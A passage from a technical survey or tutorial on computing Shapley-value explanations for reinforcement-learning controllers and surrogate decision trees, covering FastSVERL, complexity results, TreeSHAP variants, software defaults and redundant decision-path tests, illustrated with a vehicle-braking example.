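| Variables | States, at least | Updates, characteristic model | Final loss | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss |
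|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.0038 | 0.73 million | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.0036 | 0.78 million | 0.0010 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.0037 | 0.71 million | 0.0019 |

Training took about as long with 36 variables as with 24, which is a strong result because exact calculation would require 4,096 times as much computation per reference state. But the losses do not measure accuracy, as Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge. They also look small partly because the agent chooses among 81 guesses. If the agent always picks a single guess, a model that ignored the state and gave every guess a probability of 1/81 would have a loss of about 0.012.

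In one position from the largest game, the values looked sensible. The recent guesses that narrowed down the code got the most credit, while a redundant first guess and the unused slots got almost none. Beechey and Şimşek take the near-zero values for the unused slots as a sign that the approximation gives irrelevant variables zero. This is weak evidence under the conditional rule, because an empty slot can indicate how far the game has progressed, so its exact value need not be zero.

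### Old data and changing policies

When FastSVERL trains on a buffer of states from earlier policies, it weights each entry by π(*a*|*s*)/πₜ(*a*|*s*), the probability of the logged action under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. This helped in Mastermind, as reported earlier. In a small gridworld, however, the raw weights did worse than no weights, and weighting helped only after Beechey and Şimşek rescaled the weights to sum to 1 within each training batch. Clipping extreme weights made the results worse again.

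A short calculation suggests why the raw weights failed. In any given state, the average weight over the actions the old policy might have taken is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 1$$

as long as the old policy sometimes took every action the final one takes. On average, then, the weights do not make any state count for more or less, and only add noise. Correcting how often each state appears would require the ratio of visit frequencies, which is unknown. The improvement after rescaling probably depends on the batch size and on how the buffer was filled, so it may not carry over to other controllers.

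Explanation models can also be trained while the agent is still learning. In the small Mastermind game, Beechey and Şimşek made 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation models for every update to the agent. With 1 or 2 updates, the explanation error rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, because the explanations still described the old policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low.

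### Errors that the output does not reveal

The spread of a sampled estimate can indicate a large error, but a trained network returns only one set of values for each state, with no indication of their error. The efficiency correction also forces the values to sum to the correct total, so the sum cannot be used to check them. For example, if a network for 20 variables overestimates one value by 0.1 and gets the rest right, the correction subtracts 0.005 from each, leaving one value 0.095 too high and the other 19 slightly too low.

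The training losses don't reliably reveal bad explanations either. Even a perfect characteristic model has a loss above zero, since it predicts an average, and nobody knows how much of the 0.0037 in the largest game is unavoidable. The Shapley model's loss can be close to zero when the characteristic model is wrong, because it measures only how well the Shapley model fits the characteristic model. Both losses are also averages over visited states. If near-and-fast states made up 1% of visits, their explanations could be badly wrong with little effect on either loss, although those are the states where braking matters.

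An engineer can test the two models separately on a few dozen states, including rare ones. To check whether the Shapley model has learned its task, the engineer can compare its output with Shapley values computed by order sampling from the characteristic model's estimates of *v*(*C*). The engineer can then test the characteristic model by comparing those estimates with averages over matching logged states, using coalitions small enough to have many matches.

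### Which cases are provably hard

A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists. #P-hard problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder still.

When the variables are independent, the choice between the marginal and conditional rules drops out, and the difficulty depends only on the model. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that computing the Shapley values is then as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, because the values and the present output together determine the average. For the other direction, they raise each variable's probability $p_j$ of having its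 present value to $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ and compute the new average output, $\mathbb{E}_z$. This satisfies

$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k V_k$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of *v*(*C*) over all coalitions of size *k*. Repeating this for *n* + 1 values of *z* gives enough equations to find every $V_k$ without listing the coalitions. If near and fast were independent in the braking example, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the left side would be (0.4 + *z*)(0.5 + *z*) = 0.2 + 0.9*z* + *z*². The coefficients are the value with nothing known, the sum of the two single-variable values, and the value with both known. Doing the same with one variable held fixed gives that variable's Shapley value.

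Average outputs are easy to compute for linear models and decision trees, but #P-hard to compute for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units. This affects the choice of which output to explain. In a controller with two actions whose scores are weighted sums of the variables, the Shapley values of a score can be computed with one line of arithmetic, but computing those of an action's probability is #P-hard.

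*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extends the tractable cases to a broad class of logical circuits that includes decision trees. It also shows that Shapley values are hard to compute for sets of overlapping rules, such as "brake if A and B, or if B and C". No efficient randomized algorithm can guarantee a small relative error for such rule sets, and even deciding which of two variables has the larger value is hard. Order sampling can still meet the 0.01 bound because that bound limits absolute error. An estimate of 0.003 ± 0.01 meets it but doesn't determine the value's sign or rank.

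Once the variables depend on each other, the removal rule matters as well. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the rules. Together with the earlier theorems, their results give this picture:

| Model | Single baseline | Marginal, logged states | Conditional, independent variables | Conditional, logged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
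| Decision tree, average of trees, linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Majority vote of trees | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | hard | hard | hard | hard |

Computing Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with one reference state. The proof uses weighted votes like the one in the parliament example. With many parties, it is hard to decide whether a given party can ever change the result, and a sigmoid network can reproduce such a vote. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) find that for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the values can be computed in polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, but the problem stays hard if only the depth is fixed.

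These theorems describe how the worst case grows. They don't make a ten-variable network difficult, since it has only 1,024 coalitions. They also don't rule out guarantees for particular networks, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) derives provable bounds on a network's exact values. A large number of variables isn't always an obstacle either. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose coalition values are sums of products with one factor per variable, and replaces the sum over coalitions with a one-dimensional integral. It explained a survival model with 396,065 variables exactly in about five minutes, or in 0.36 seconds with a guaranteed error of at most one millionth.

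### Why the distribution matters for a controller's data

Shapley values are easy to compute for a tree under either the marginal or the conditional rule if we assume its variables are independent. But a controller's actions make its variables dependent, so this assumption changes the values. In the braking example, it would give distance 0.45 and speed 0.35, which match neither the marginal nor the conditional values. The base value would be 0.2 instead of 0.1.

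Using the log itself avoids this error. Marginal values on a tree remain tractable, but conditional values become hard to compute, even for a policy that depends on only one variable, because each coalition selects a different set of matching states. Van den Broeck and colleagues find this hardness surprising, since a single pass through the log is enough to compute the average output.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, identify a middle case. Conditional values on a tree are tractable if the variables form a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

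$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = P(X_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(X_{i+1}\mid X_i)$$

The Markov chain in the theorem runs across the variables within one state. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a different chain, formed by successive states over time, so a controller can meet that assumption without being covered by the theorem. A row of traffic detectors along a lane might fit the theorem's chain approximately, as might a state made up of the last ten readings from one sensor. Distance, speed, road gradient and brake temperature have no obvious order of this kind.

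### Choosing a method

Exact calculation is usually practical with up to about 15 variables. With 15 variables and 100 reference states, explaining one state takes 3.3 million evaluations, or about three seconds at a million per second. Laflamme and colleagues' gear-shifting network has only three variables, so even with 1,000 reference states an exact explanation takes 8,000 evaluations and would fit easily into the half second between the network's decisions.

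For more variables and up to a few thousand states, order sampling or KernelSHAP with paired sampling is better. Some of Engelhardt and colleagues' KernelSHAP runs took hours for 1,000 states, which is acceptable for investigating an incident afterwards but not while a vehicle is moving.

A trained network becomes worthwhile when there are many more states to explain or when answers must arrive during operation. The largest Mastermind game needed about 1.9 million updates for the two models, or roughly 480 million training examples if each update used 256 states. Order sampling with 36 variables and 10,000 orders takes 360,000 evaluations per state. The two methods therefore require the same amount of computation at about 1,300 states, or somewhat more because a training step takes more computation than an evaluation. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the Shapley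 model plus the correction. If the policy is still changing, the comparison must also include retraining.

An engineer who wants marginal values and already has a surrogate tree can avoid these approximations, because exact values for the tree take little computation at any of these sizes. However, these values describe the tree rather than the agent.

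## Computing the values on a decision tree

A decision tree is easier to explain exactly than a neural network because its output is a sum over leaves. Let $c_\ell$ be the value that leaf ℓ stores for the explained output, such as the probability of braking. Then

$$f(s)=\sum_\ell c_\ell\,\mathbf{1}[\,s \text{ passes every test on the path to } \ell\,]$$

A decision tree's output can be written as a sum with one term per leaf. Each state reaches exactly one leaf, so only that leaf's term is non-zero. Shapley values are linear, so an algorithm can calculate them for each leaf separately and add them up. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats each leaf as a rule, such as "1 if near and fast, otherwise 0". A variable that is not tested on the path to a leaf cannot affect its rule, so it gets zero from that leaf. In a tree with 50 variables and six tests on each path, each leaf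 involves at most six variables, and so at most 64 coalitions instead of 2⁵⁰.

Deep paths would still take a long time to compute, because 30 variables form over a billion coalitions. Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP, the first algorithm that calculates exact values on trees in polynomial time. Its interventional and path-dependent variants use different removal rules.

### The interventional rule

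The interventional variant calculates marginal values by averaging over reference states. With a single reference state, there are four possibilities for each test on the path to a leaf, as Nadel and Wettenstein set out:

- If both the explained state and the reference state pass, the test imposes no condition.
- If only the explained state passes, the variable must be known.
- If only the reference state passes, the variable must be unknown.
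- If neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf.

Suppose that reaching a leaf requires *a* variables to be known and *b* to be unknown. Adding one of the *a* variables changes whether the leaf is reached only if it comes after the other *a* − 1 and before all *b*. This happens in a fraction $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ of the orders, so the leaf contributes $c_\ell\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ to that variable's Shapley value. By the same reasoning, the leaf contributes $-c_\ell\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ to the Shapley value of each of the *b* variables.

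For example, in the near-and-slow state with far-and-fast as the reference, reaching the braking leaf requires distance to be known and speed to be unknown, so distance gets 0.5 and speed gets −0.5. Using the formula does not require listing coalitions, however long the path is.

### The path-dependent rule

The path-dependent variant needs no reference states. It uses the number of training states that reached each node, which tree software normally stores. Let $N_t$ be that number for node *t*. The value of a coalition *C* at a node is defined recursively:

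$$v_t(C)=\begin{cases}c_t & \text{if } t \text{ is a leaf}\\[2pt] v_{\text{next}}(C) & \text{if } t \text{ tests a variable in } C\\[2pt] \dfrac{N_{\text{left}}}{N_t}\,v_{\text{left}}(C)+\dfrac{N_{\text{right}}}{N_t}\,v_{\text{right}}(C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here "next" is the branch that the explained state takes. If the tested variable is known, the algorithm follows that branch. If it is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by training counts. The coalition's value for the whole tree is the value at the root.

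Suppose the braking controller's two trees were trained on 100 states in the usual proportions. Tree 1 tests distance first. If only distance is known, the algorithm follows the near branch, where 10 of the 40 training states are fast, so the probability of braking is 0.25. If only speed is known, the algorithm averages over both branches at the root. Because the vehicle is fast, the near branch leads to braking. Only that branch does, and its weight is 0.4, so the probability of braking is 0.4.

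Tree 2 tests speed first. If only distance is known, the algorithm averages over the fast and slow branches, which have equal weight, and gets 0.5. If only speed is known, it follows the fast branch, where 10 of the 50 training states are near, and gets 0.2.

| | Tree 1, path-dependent | Tree 2, path-dependent | Either tree, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, nothing known | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
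| Only distance known | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only speed known | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of distance** | **0.375** | **0.6** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of speed** | **0.525** | **0.3** | **0.4** |

The two trees make the same choice in every state, but speed has the larger path-dependent value in Tree 1 and distance has the larger one in Tree 2. The interventional values are the same for both trees because they depend only on the tree's outputs and the reference states.

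The path-dependent rule is quick to compute because each leaf's contribution is a product. Let $q_i$ be 1 divided by the branch proportions at all of the path's tests on variable *i*, or 0 if the explained state fails any of those tests. Then the contribution of leaf ℓ is

$$v_\ell(C)=c_\ell\,\frac{N_\ell}{N}\prod_{i\in C}q_i$$

where *N* is the number of training states. For the braking leaf of Tree 1, $N_\ell/N$ is 0.1, distance has a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and speed has a factor of 1/0.25 = 4. Yu and colleagues put these factors into a polynomial:

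$$0.1\,(1+2.5y)(1+4y)=0.1+0.65y+y^2$$

Each coefficient is the sum of the values of all coalitions of one size, so 0.65 is 0.25 for distance alone plus 0.4 for speed alone. To find the Shapley value of distance, we remove its factor and multiply the rest by 2.5 − 1, which gives 0.15 + 0.6*y*. These coefficients are the gains from adding distance before speed and after it, and their average, 0.375, is the Shapley value. With more variables, the algorithm divides each coefficient by the number of coalitions of that size before averaging. For a path with 30 variables, a polynomial with 31 coefficients replaces a sum over about a billion coalitions.

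### Why the tree's layout changes the values

Each tree's path-dependent values mix the marginal and conditional rules. In Tree 1, the 0.25 for distance alone is the conditional value, because the algorithm follows the near branch and then counts only near states. The 0.4 for speed alone is the marginal value, because the algorithm uses the overall share of near states at the root, even though the vehicle is fast and only 20% of fast states are near. Tree 2 has the conditional value for speed alone and the marginal value for distance alone.

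The branch proportion at a test depends on the tests above it but not on known variables that the tree tests further down. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the "path dependency issue".

The values also match two rows of the earlier table of causal Shapley values. Tree 1 matches the row where distance affects speed, and Tree 2 matches the row where speed affects distance. The order of the tests has the same effect here as a causal assumption, although CART chose that order because of a small difference in impurity.

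Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, show that the problem can arise between trees that a training algorithm could hardly tell apart. Their example has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which range from −1 to 1:

| Region | Share of data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| only $x_2$ negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| only $x_1$ negative | 27% | 1 |
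| both positive | 39% | 2 |

One tree tests $x_2$ first and the other tests $x_1$ first, and both reproduce these outputs exactly. The Gini impurity left after the first test is 0.319 for one tree and 0.317 for the other, so a small change in the data could lead the algorithm to pick either. In the region where only $x_1$ is negative, the output is 1, against an average of 1.74. The Shapley values there, worked out from these numbers, are:

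| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The ranking therefore reverses for 27% of the data. The braking controller has a similar problem. In about one in ten training samples of 100 states, CART would choose Tree 2 instead of Tree 1, and the path-dependent ranking would usually reverse.

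Lundberg and colleagues write that their method assigns credit impartially, regardless of a variable's depth in the tree. Filom and colleagues note that the path-dependent rule gives the marginal values when the variables are independent, so the claim holds in that case. It does not hold for the braking controller, because its variables are dependent. Filom and colleagues find the same sensitivity to the tree's layout in two related methods, including an older one that credits only the variables on the decision path.

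### Why more training data does not help

As the training set grows, the branch proportions approach the true probabilities, but the rule combines them differently in each tree. For distance alone, Tree 1 uses the share of near states that are fast, which approaches 25%, while Tree 2 uses the share of all states that are fast, which approaches 50%. The values in the braking table use the exact visit frequencies, so they are what each tree would give with unlimited data. A larger log would make CART choose Tree 1 more reliably, but that tree's values of 0.375 and 0.525 match neither the marginal nor the conditional values.

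The stored counts are also not enough to calculate the marginal values, which require the share of all states in which the vehicle is fast. Tree 1 puts every far state in a single leaf and does not record how many of them are fast. Filom and colleagues identify an exception, the oblivious tree, which uses the same test at every node on a level. An oblivious version of Tree 1 would test speed in the far branch too, even though the action there does not depend on it. Its four leaves would hold 10, 30, 40 and 20 training states, and these counts are enough to calculate the marginal values of 0.5 and 0.4.

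CatBoost, a widely used library for training trees, builds oblivious trees. Filom and colleagues calculate the marginal values for every leaf of such a tree in advance from the training counts, so explaining a state later only requires looking them up. An engineer can also expand an ordinary surrogate tree into an oblivious one, but then has to run the log through the expanded tree to get the missing counts.

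### How close are path-dependent values to conditional values?

Some researchers prefer the path-dependent rule because they see it as an approximation to the conditional rule. Li, Yu and Low (2026) choose it for this reason in *TreeGrad-Ranker* and cite the objection that marginal values rely on unrealistic inputs. The braking example only partly supports this choice. When only speed is known, the path-dependent rule on Tree 1 gives braking a probability of 0.4, the same value that the marginal rule gets using hybrid states.

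The approximation also fails for variables that the tree never tests. If the vehicle has a second distance sensor that always gives the same reading as the first but does not appear in Tree 1, the second sensor's path-dependent value is 0, while its conditional value is 0.183.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured the error on data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. They generated 10,000 data points, each with five normally distributed variables and a response that was a weighted sum of the five. Each pair of variables had a correlation of 0.7. They trained a random forest, which averages many trees, and explained its output for 1,000 new points. For each point, they divided the error in each variable's Shapley value by the size of the true value and added up the five results.

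The relative errors of path-dependent TreeSHAP added up to 3.31 on average, or about 66% per variable. This measure can exaggerate the error, because even a small difference counts heavily when the true value is close to zero. The rankings were more accurate: on average, TreeSHAP correctly identified 86% of the variables with the three highest and three lowest values.

In a second experiment, Amoukou and colleagues varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99. TreeSHAP was accurate when the variables were independent, but as the correlation rose it fell behind an estimator of their own, which works leaf by leaf. For a coalition *C*, this estimator first finds the leaves that the known values do not rule out. It weights each of them by

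$$\frac{\text{training states in the leaf}}{\text{training states whose variables in } C \text{ pass the leaf's tests}}$$

and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the first experiment, this reduced the total error from 3.31 to 0.90 and raised the ranking score from 86% to 94%.

Applying the leaf-based estimator to the near-and-fast state shows both the improvement and what remains of the problem. Suppose only speed is known in Tree 1. The braking leaf gets a weight of 10/50 = 0.2, because 50 training states are fast. The far leaf has no speed test, so all 100 states count and its weight is 60/100 = 0.6. After rescaling, the probability of braking is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is closer to the true conditional value of 0.2 than TreeSHAP's 0.4. The resulting Shapley values are:

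| | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| True conditional values | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Leaf-based estimator, Tree 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leaf-based estimator, Tree 2 | 0.517 | 0.383 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, Tree 1 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, Tree 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The leaf-based values are closer to the true ones on both trees, but they still depend on the layout. The estimator is also slower than TreeSHAP. On a census dataset with 12 variables, explaining 1,000 predictions took 64 seconds, compared with 3.3. On a dataset with 500 variables, it took 65 seconds, compared with 0.1.

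A simpler estimator from the same paper divides each variable into ten ranges and counts the training states that match on the known variables. It would be exact for the braking controller, whose variables have only two values each, but it finds too few matching states as the number of variables grows.

Zhou and colleagues correct the branch proportions instead. At each test, they train small models that use the known variables to predict which branch a state takes. At the root of Tree 1, such a model would learn that only 20% of fast states are near, and the method would produce the conditional Shapley values. It needs up to eight models per test if it considers three known variables at a time, so it is practical only for small trees.

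### Which variant the software uses

The most common tool for computing these values is TreeExplainer, the part of the `shap` Python package that handles trees. It can return either path-dependent or interventional values, depending on its arguments and the software version. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent rule as the default. By 2023, according to Filom and colleagues, the default was interventional.

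The interventional rule needs reference states, but many users supply only the model. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) show in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that, without reference states, TreeExplainer returns path-dependent values calculated by XGBoost for models from that library, which is popular for training ensembles of trees. XGBoost's own option for Shapley values, `pred_contribs`, is also path-dependent. They describe the path-dependent variant as the most widely used in practice because it is fast to compute.

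An engineer who wants marginal values should therefore pass reference states and explicitly set the option `feature_perturbation` to `"interventional"`. The engineer can't tell from the base value which variant produced the results, since it is 0.1 under both in the braking example.

Nadel and Wettenstein report that when a reference set has more than 100 rows, the `shap` package uses only the first 100, without warning. In a controller's log, these are usually consecutive states. At two decisions per second, they cover only the first 50 seconds of driving, when the vehicle may still be leaving a car park. Shuffling the log first gives a random sample, although 100 states may still be too few for a stable ranking.

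### Running times and rounding errors

For a tree with *L* leaves and depth *D*, path-dependent TreeSHAP takes time proportional to $LD^2$ per explained state. Yu and colleagues' Linear TreeShap reduces this to $LD$ by sharing work between leaves whose paths overlap. This would reduce the work by up to a factor of 15 for Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers, whose trees are 15 tests deep.

However, Linear TreeShap can magnify rounding errors. It stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points and later recovers the sum it needs by inverting a matrix. The matrix's condition number, which limits how much the inversion can magnify an error, grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found that it exceeds 100,000 at a depth of 20. In double precision, this can turn a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ into about 10⁻¹¹, which is harmless, but the error can be much larger in deeper trees. In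 their experiments, the error of Linear TreeShap was up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. If TreeGrad-Shap is accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶, Linear TreeShap's error could reach about 0.1, as large as the gap between distance and speed in the braking example.

TreeGrad-Shap avoids the matrix by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose every other variable is known with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The expected gain from adding variable *i*, averaged over all *p* from 0 to 1, is its Shapley value. For distance in Tree 1, the gain is 0.15 if speed is unknown and 0.6 if it is known, so

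$$\phi_{\text{distance}}=\int_0^1\big[0.15(1-p)+0.6p\big]\,dp=0.375$$

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. If no path tests more than *d* different variables, *d*/2 points, rounded up, are enough. The braking tree needs only one, at *p* = 0.5. TreeGrad-Shap takes time proportional to $LD$, like Linear TreeShap.

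Wettenstein and colleagues' method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, always uses eight points, which gives exact values for up to 16 distinct variables on a path. With more variables, the error in their tests was still below single-precision rounding error. Because the number of points is fixed, the time per state depends in practice only on the size of the tree. On 12 XGBoost models, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as an earlier GPU version on a GPU. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0.

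The same tests showed that TreeSHAP becomes unstable beyond a depth of 32, because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. Wettenstein and colleagues detected this by checking whether the Shapley values added up to the model's output minus the base value. An engineer can run the same check on any surrogate tree.

The interventional variant was much slower until recently because it compared every explained state with every reference state. Nadel and Wettenstein's Woodelf algorithm groups states by the tests they pass on the path to each leaf. A path with *D* tests allows at most 2ᴰ patterns of passed and failed tests. Reference states with the same pattern have the same effect at that leaf, so the algorithm counts the states in each pattern once and then looks up the result for each explained state. The work grows with the number of explained states plus the number of reference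 states, instead of their product.

In the test described earlier, with five million reference rows, Woodelf took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The fastest earlier method took 44 minutes, and Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the `shap` package would have taken eight years.

That test used trees only six tests deep, and Woodelf's preparation time grows as 3ᴰ. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, reduce this to 2ᴰ by exploiting regularities in the table of patterns. They explained about 118,000 rows against 472,000 reference rows with ensembles of 100 trees:

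| Depth | Fastest earlier method | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | out of memory | 3 hours |

A surrogate for a controller is usually a single tree, which needs far less computation than these ensembles. So speed is no longer a good reason to accept path-dependent values for a surrogate when a log of reference states is available.

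## Reading the values beside the tree's decision path

A surrogate tree's decision path already gives a reason for each action by listing the tests that led to it. In the far-and-fast state, Tree 1 tests only the distance and does not brake because the obstacle is far. An engineer who reads this path may wonder what Shapley values add.

In this state they add the speed. With nothing known, the probability of braking is 0.1. Learning that the obstacle is far lowers it to 0, whatever the speed. Learning only that the vehicle is fast raises it to 0.4, because the obstacle is near in 40% of visited states. The marginal values for braking follow:

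| Order | Gain from distance | Gain from speed |
|---|---|---|
| distance, then speed | −0.1 | 0 |
| speed, then distance | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| average | **−0.25** | **0.15** |

High speed has a Shapley value of 0.15 in favour of braking, but the value for distance outweighs it. Tree 1's path omits speed because the tree tests it only when the obstacle is near. The 0.15 comes from comparing this state with reference states, some of which have a near obstacle. Speed did not affect the action in this state, since the controller would not brake at any speed with the obstacle so far away.

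### What the path and the values each provide

The far-and-slow state follows the same path through Tree 1, but both of its marginal values are −0.05. The difference between the two states matters in practice because only the fast vehicle would brake if an obstacle suddenly appeared.

Shapley values are also on the same scale in every state, so an engineer can average them over a log. The average absolute value, weighted by visits, is 0.22 for distance and 0.20 for speed. Counting how often a tree tests each feature is less useful, because the two trees' counts suggest opposite rankings for the same controller. Tree 1 tests distance on every visit and speed on 40% of them, while Tree 2 tests speed on every visit and distance on half.

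Unlike the Shapley values, the decision path contains the exact cutoffs. For example, if the vehicle only travels at 5 or 25 metres per second, its marginal values are the same whether "fast" begins at 12 or 20.

The tree also shows how the variables combine. In the near-and-fast state, distance and speed have positive values of 0.5 and 0.4. Both would also be positive, at 0.1 each, if the controller braked whenever either condition held, so the engineer cannot tell from the signs alone whether one condition would be enough. In Tree 1, the engineer can see from the other branch of the last test that a slow vehicle would not brake. A tree for the "either" rule would reach "brake" after a single test.

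*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) represents an agent's policy as a decision tree and explains the agent's choices to people by combining the tree's tests with a causal model and a prediction of what the agent will do later. In a study with 90 people and three tasks, these explanations gave better results than two alternatives. The study doesn't isolate the contribution of the tests, because the explanations had several other parts.

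### Tests that the action did not need

A path can also include a reading that isn't needed to determine the action. In the far-and-fast state, distance alone determines the action, but Tree 2 tests speed and then distance, so both readings appear to matter.

A sufficient set makes this exact. It is a set of variables whose present values fix the action whatever the others are. It is minimal if removing any one variable would leave a set that is no longer sufficient. The braking controller has these:

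| State | Tested by Tree 1 | Tested by Tree 2 | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, fast | distance, speed | speed, distance | {distance, speed} |
| near, slow | distance, speed | speed | {speed} |
| far, fast | distance | speed, distance | {distance} |
| far, slow | distance | speed | {distance} and {speed} |

One of the three paths in each tree contains a redundant test. That path accounts for 30% of visits in Tree 1 and 40% in Tree 2. In the far-and-slow state, either reading alone would rule out braking, but each tree shows only one of them.

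Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva drew attention to redundant tests in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020). Their longer study, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), measured how common these tests are in trees trained on 67 public datasets with two tools. On average, 32.1% of paths had a redundant test with one tool and 46.9% with the other. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively.

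Well-trained trees can have this problem too. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, each with at least one redundant path. Eight of them, like the braking trees, have three paths, one of which is redundant. In trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. Deep trees can have much more redundancy within a path. One path in a tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, although five or six variables were enough to determine the output.

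Izza and colleagues also prove that some rules make redundant tests unavoidable. Suppose a controller brakes if any of *m* warning signals is on. Every tree that reproduces this rule exactly, including the smallest, has to test the signals one after another. When only the last signal tested is on, the path contains all *m* tests, even though that signal alone is sufficient for braking.

Redundant tests are easy to remove. One of their methods works as follows:

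1. Take the path to be explained, and find every path in the tree that ends in a different action.
2. For each of those paths, list the variables on which it conflicts with the explained path, meaning that no single value could pass both paths' tests.
3. Start with all the variables on the explained path. Drop each one in turn if the remaining variables still include at least one from every list.

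For Tree 2's path in the far-and-fast state, the only path with a different action tests for a fast vehicle and a near obstacle. The two paths conflict only on distance, so the method drops speed. The shortened explanation keeps the tree's cutoffs. "The distance is over 30 metres" is more informative than "the distance is 60 metres", which a sufficient set for one particular state would give. Removing the redundancy from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds with one training tool and 0.29 seconds with the other.

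The results of Izza and colleagues are a reason to shorten a decision tree's paths before reading them. Their conclusion that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretability means short explanations, seems too strong, since a path with a redundant test is still a correct rule and shortening it takes a fraction of a second.

Sufficient sets share a weakness with marginal values, since both account for states that may never occur. For example, a controller for the vehicle whose two distance sensors always agree might brake only if both read near and the vehicle is fast. The minimal sufficient set for braking then contains both sensors, even though speed and either sensor would determine the action in actual operation.

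### Saabas's method: crediting each test on the path

An older method, which Saabas proposed as a heuristic and Lundberg and colleagues later analysed, uses the decision path to score the variables. Each node has an average output over the training states that reached it. The method assigns the change in this average from one node on the path to the next to the variable tested at the first node.

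In the near-and-fast state, Tree 1's averages are 0.1 at the root, 0.25 after the distance test and 1 at the leaf, so distance gets 0.15 and speed gets 0.75. Tree 2's averages are 0.1 at the root, 0.2 after the speed test and 1 at the leaf, so speed gets 0.1 and distance gets 0.8.

| Method | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas, Tree 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Saabas, Tree 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | 0.5 | 0.4 |

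Lundberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which variables are introduced. Saabas's method uses only the order in which the tree tests them. In an AND function, most of the change in output comes when the last condition is met, so the last variable tested gets most of the credit. Path-dependent TreeSHAP averages over all orders, which reduces the difference between the two trees but does not eliminate it.

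Saabas's scores can fall when a variable becomes more important. Suppose training produced Tree 2, which gives distance a score of 0.8. The controller then changes so that it also brakes on 20% of its visits to near-and-slow states. Distance now matters more than before, because a near obstacle makes a difference even at low speed. With the new data, CART would test distance first, since the weighted impurity is 0.19 for a distance test and 0.27 for a speed test. The averages along the new path are 0.16, 0.4 and 1, so the score for distance falls to 0.24. Its marginal Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.52.

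Lundberg and colleagues also compared the methods with people's judgements in 12 simple scenarios. Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all 12, but Saabas's scores did not. The researchers show that Saabas's scores approach Shapley values in a very large ensemble of random, fully grown trees with binary variables, because together the trees cover all the orders of the variables. A surrogate is usually a single tree, so it doesn't benefit from this.

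### Credit for variables that could not change the action

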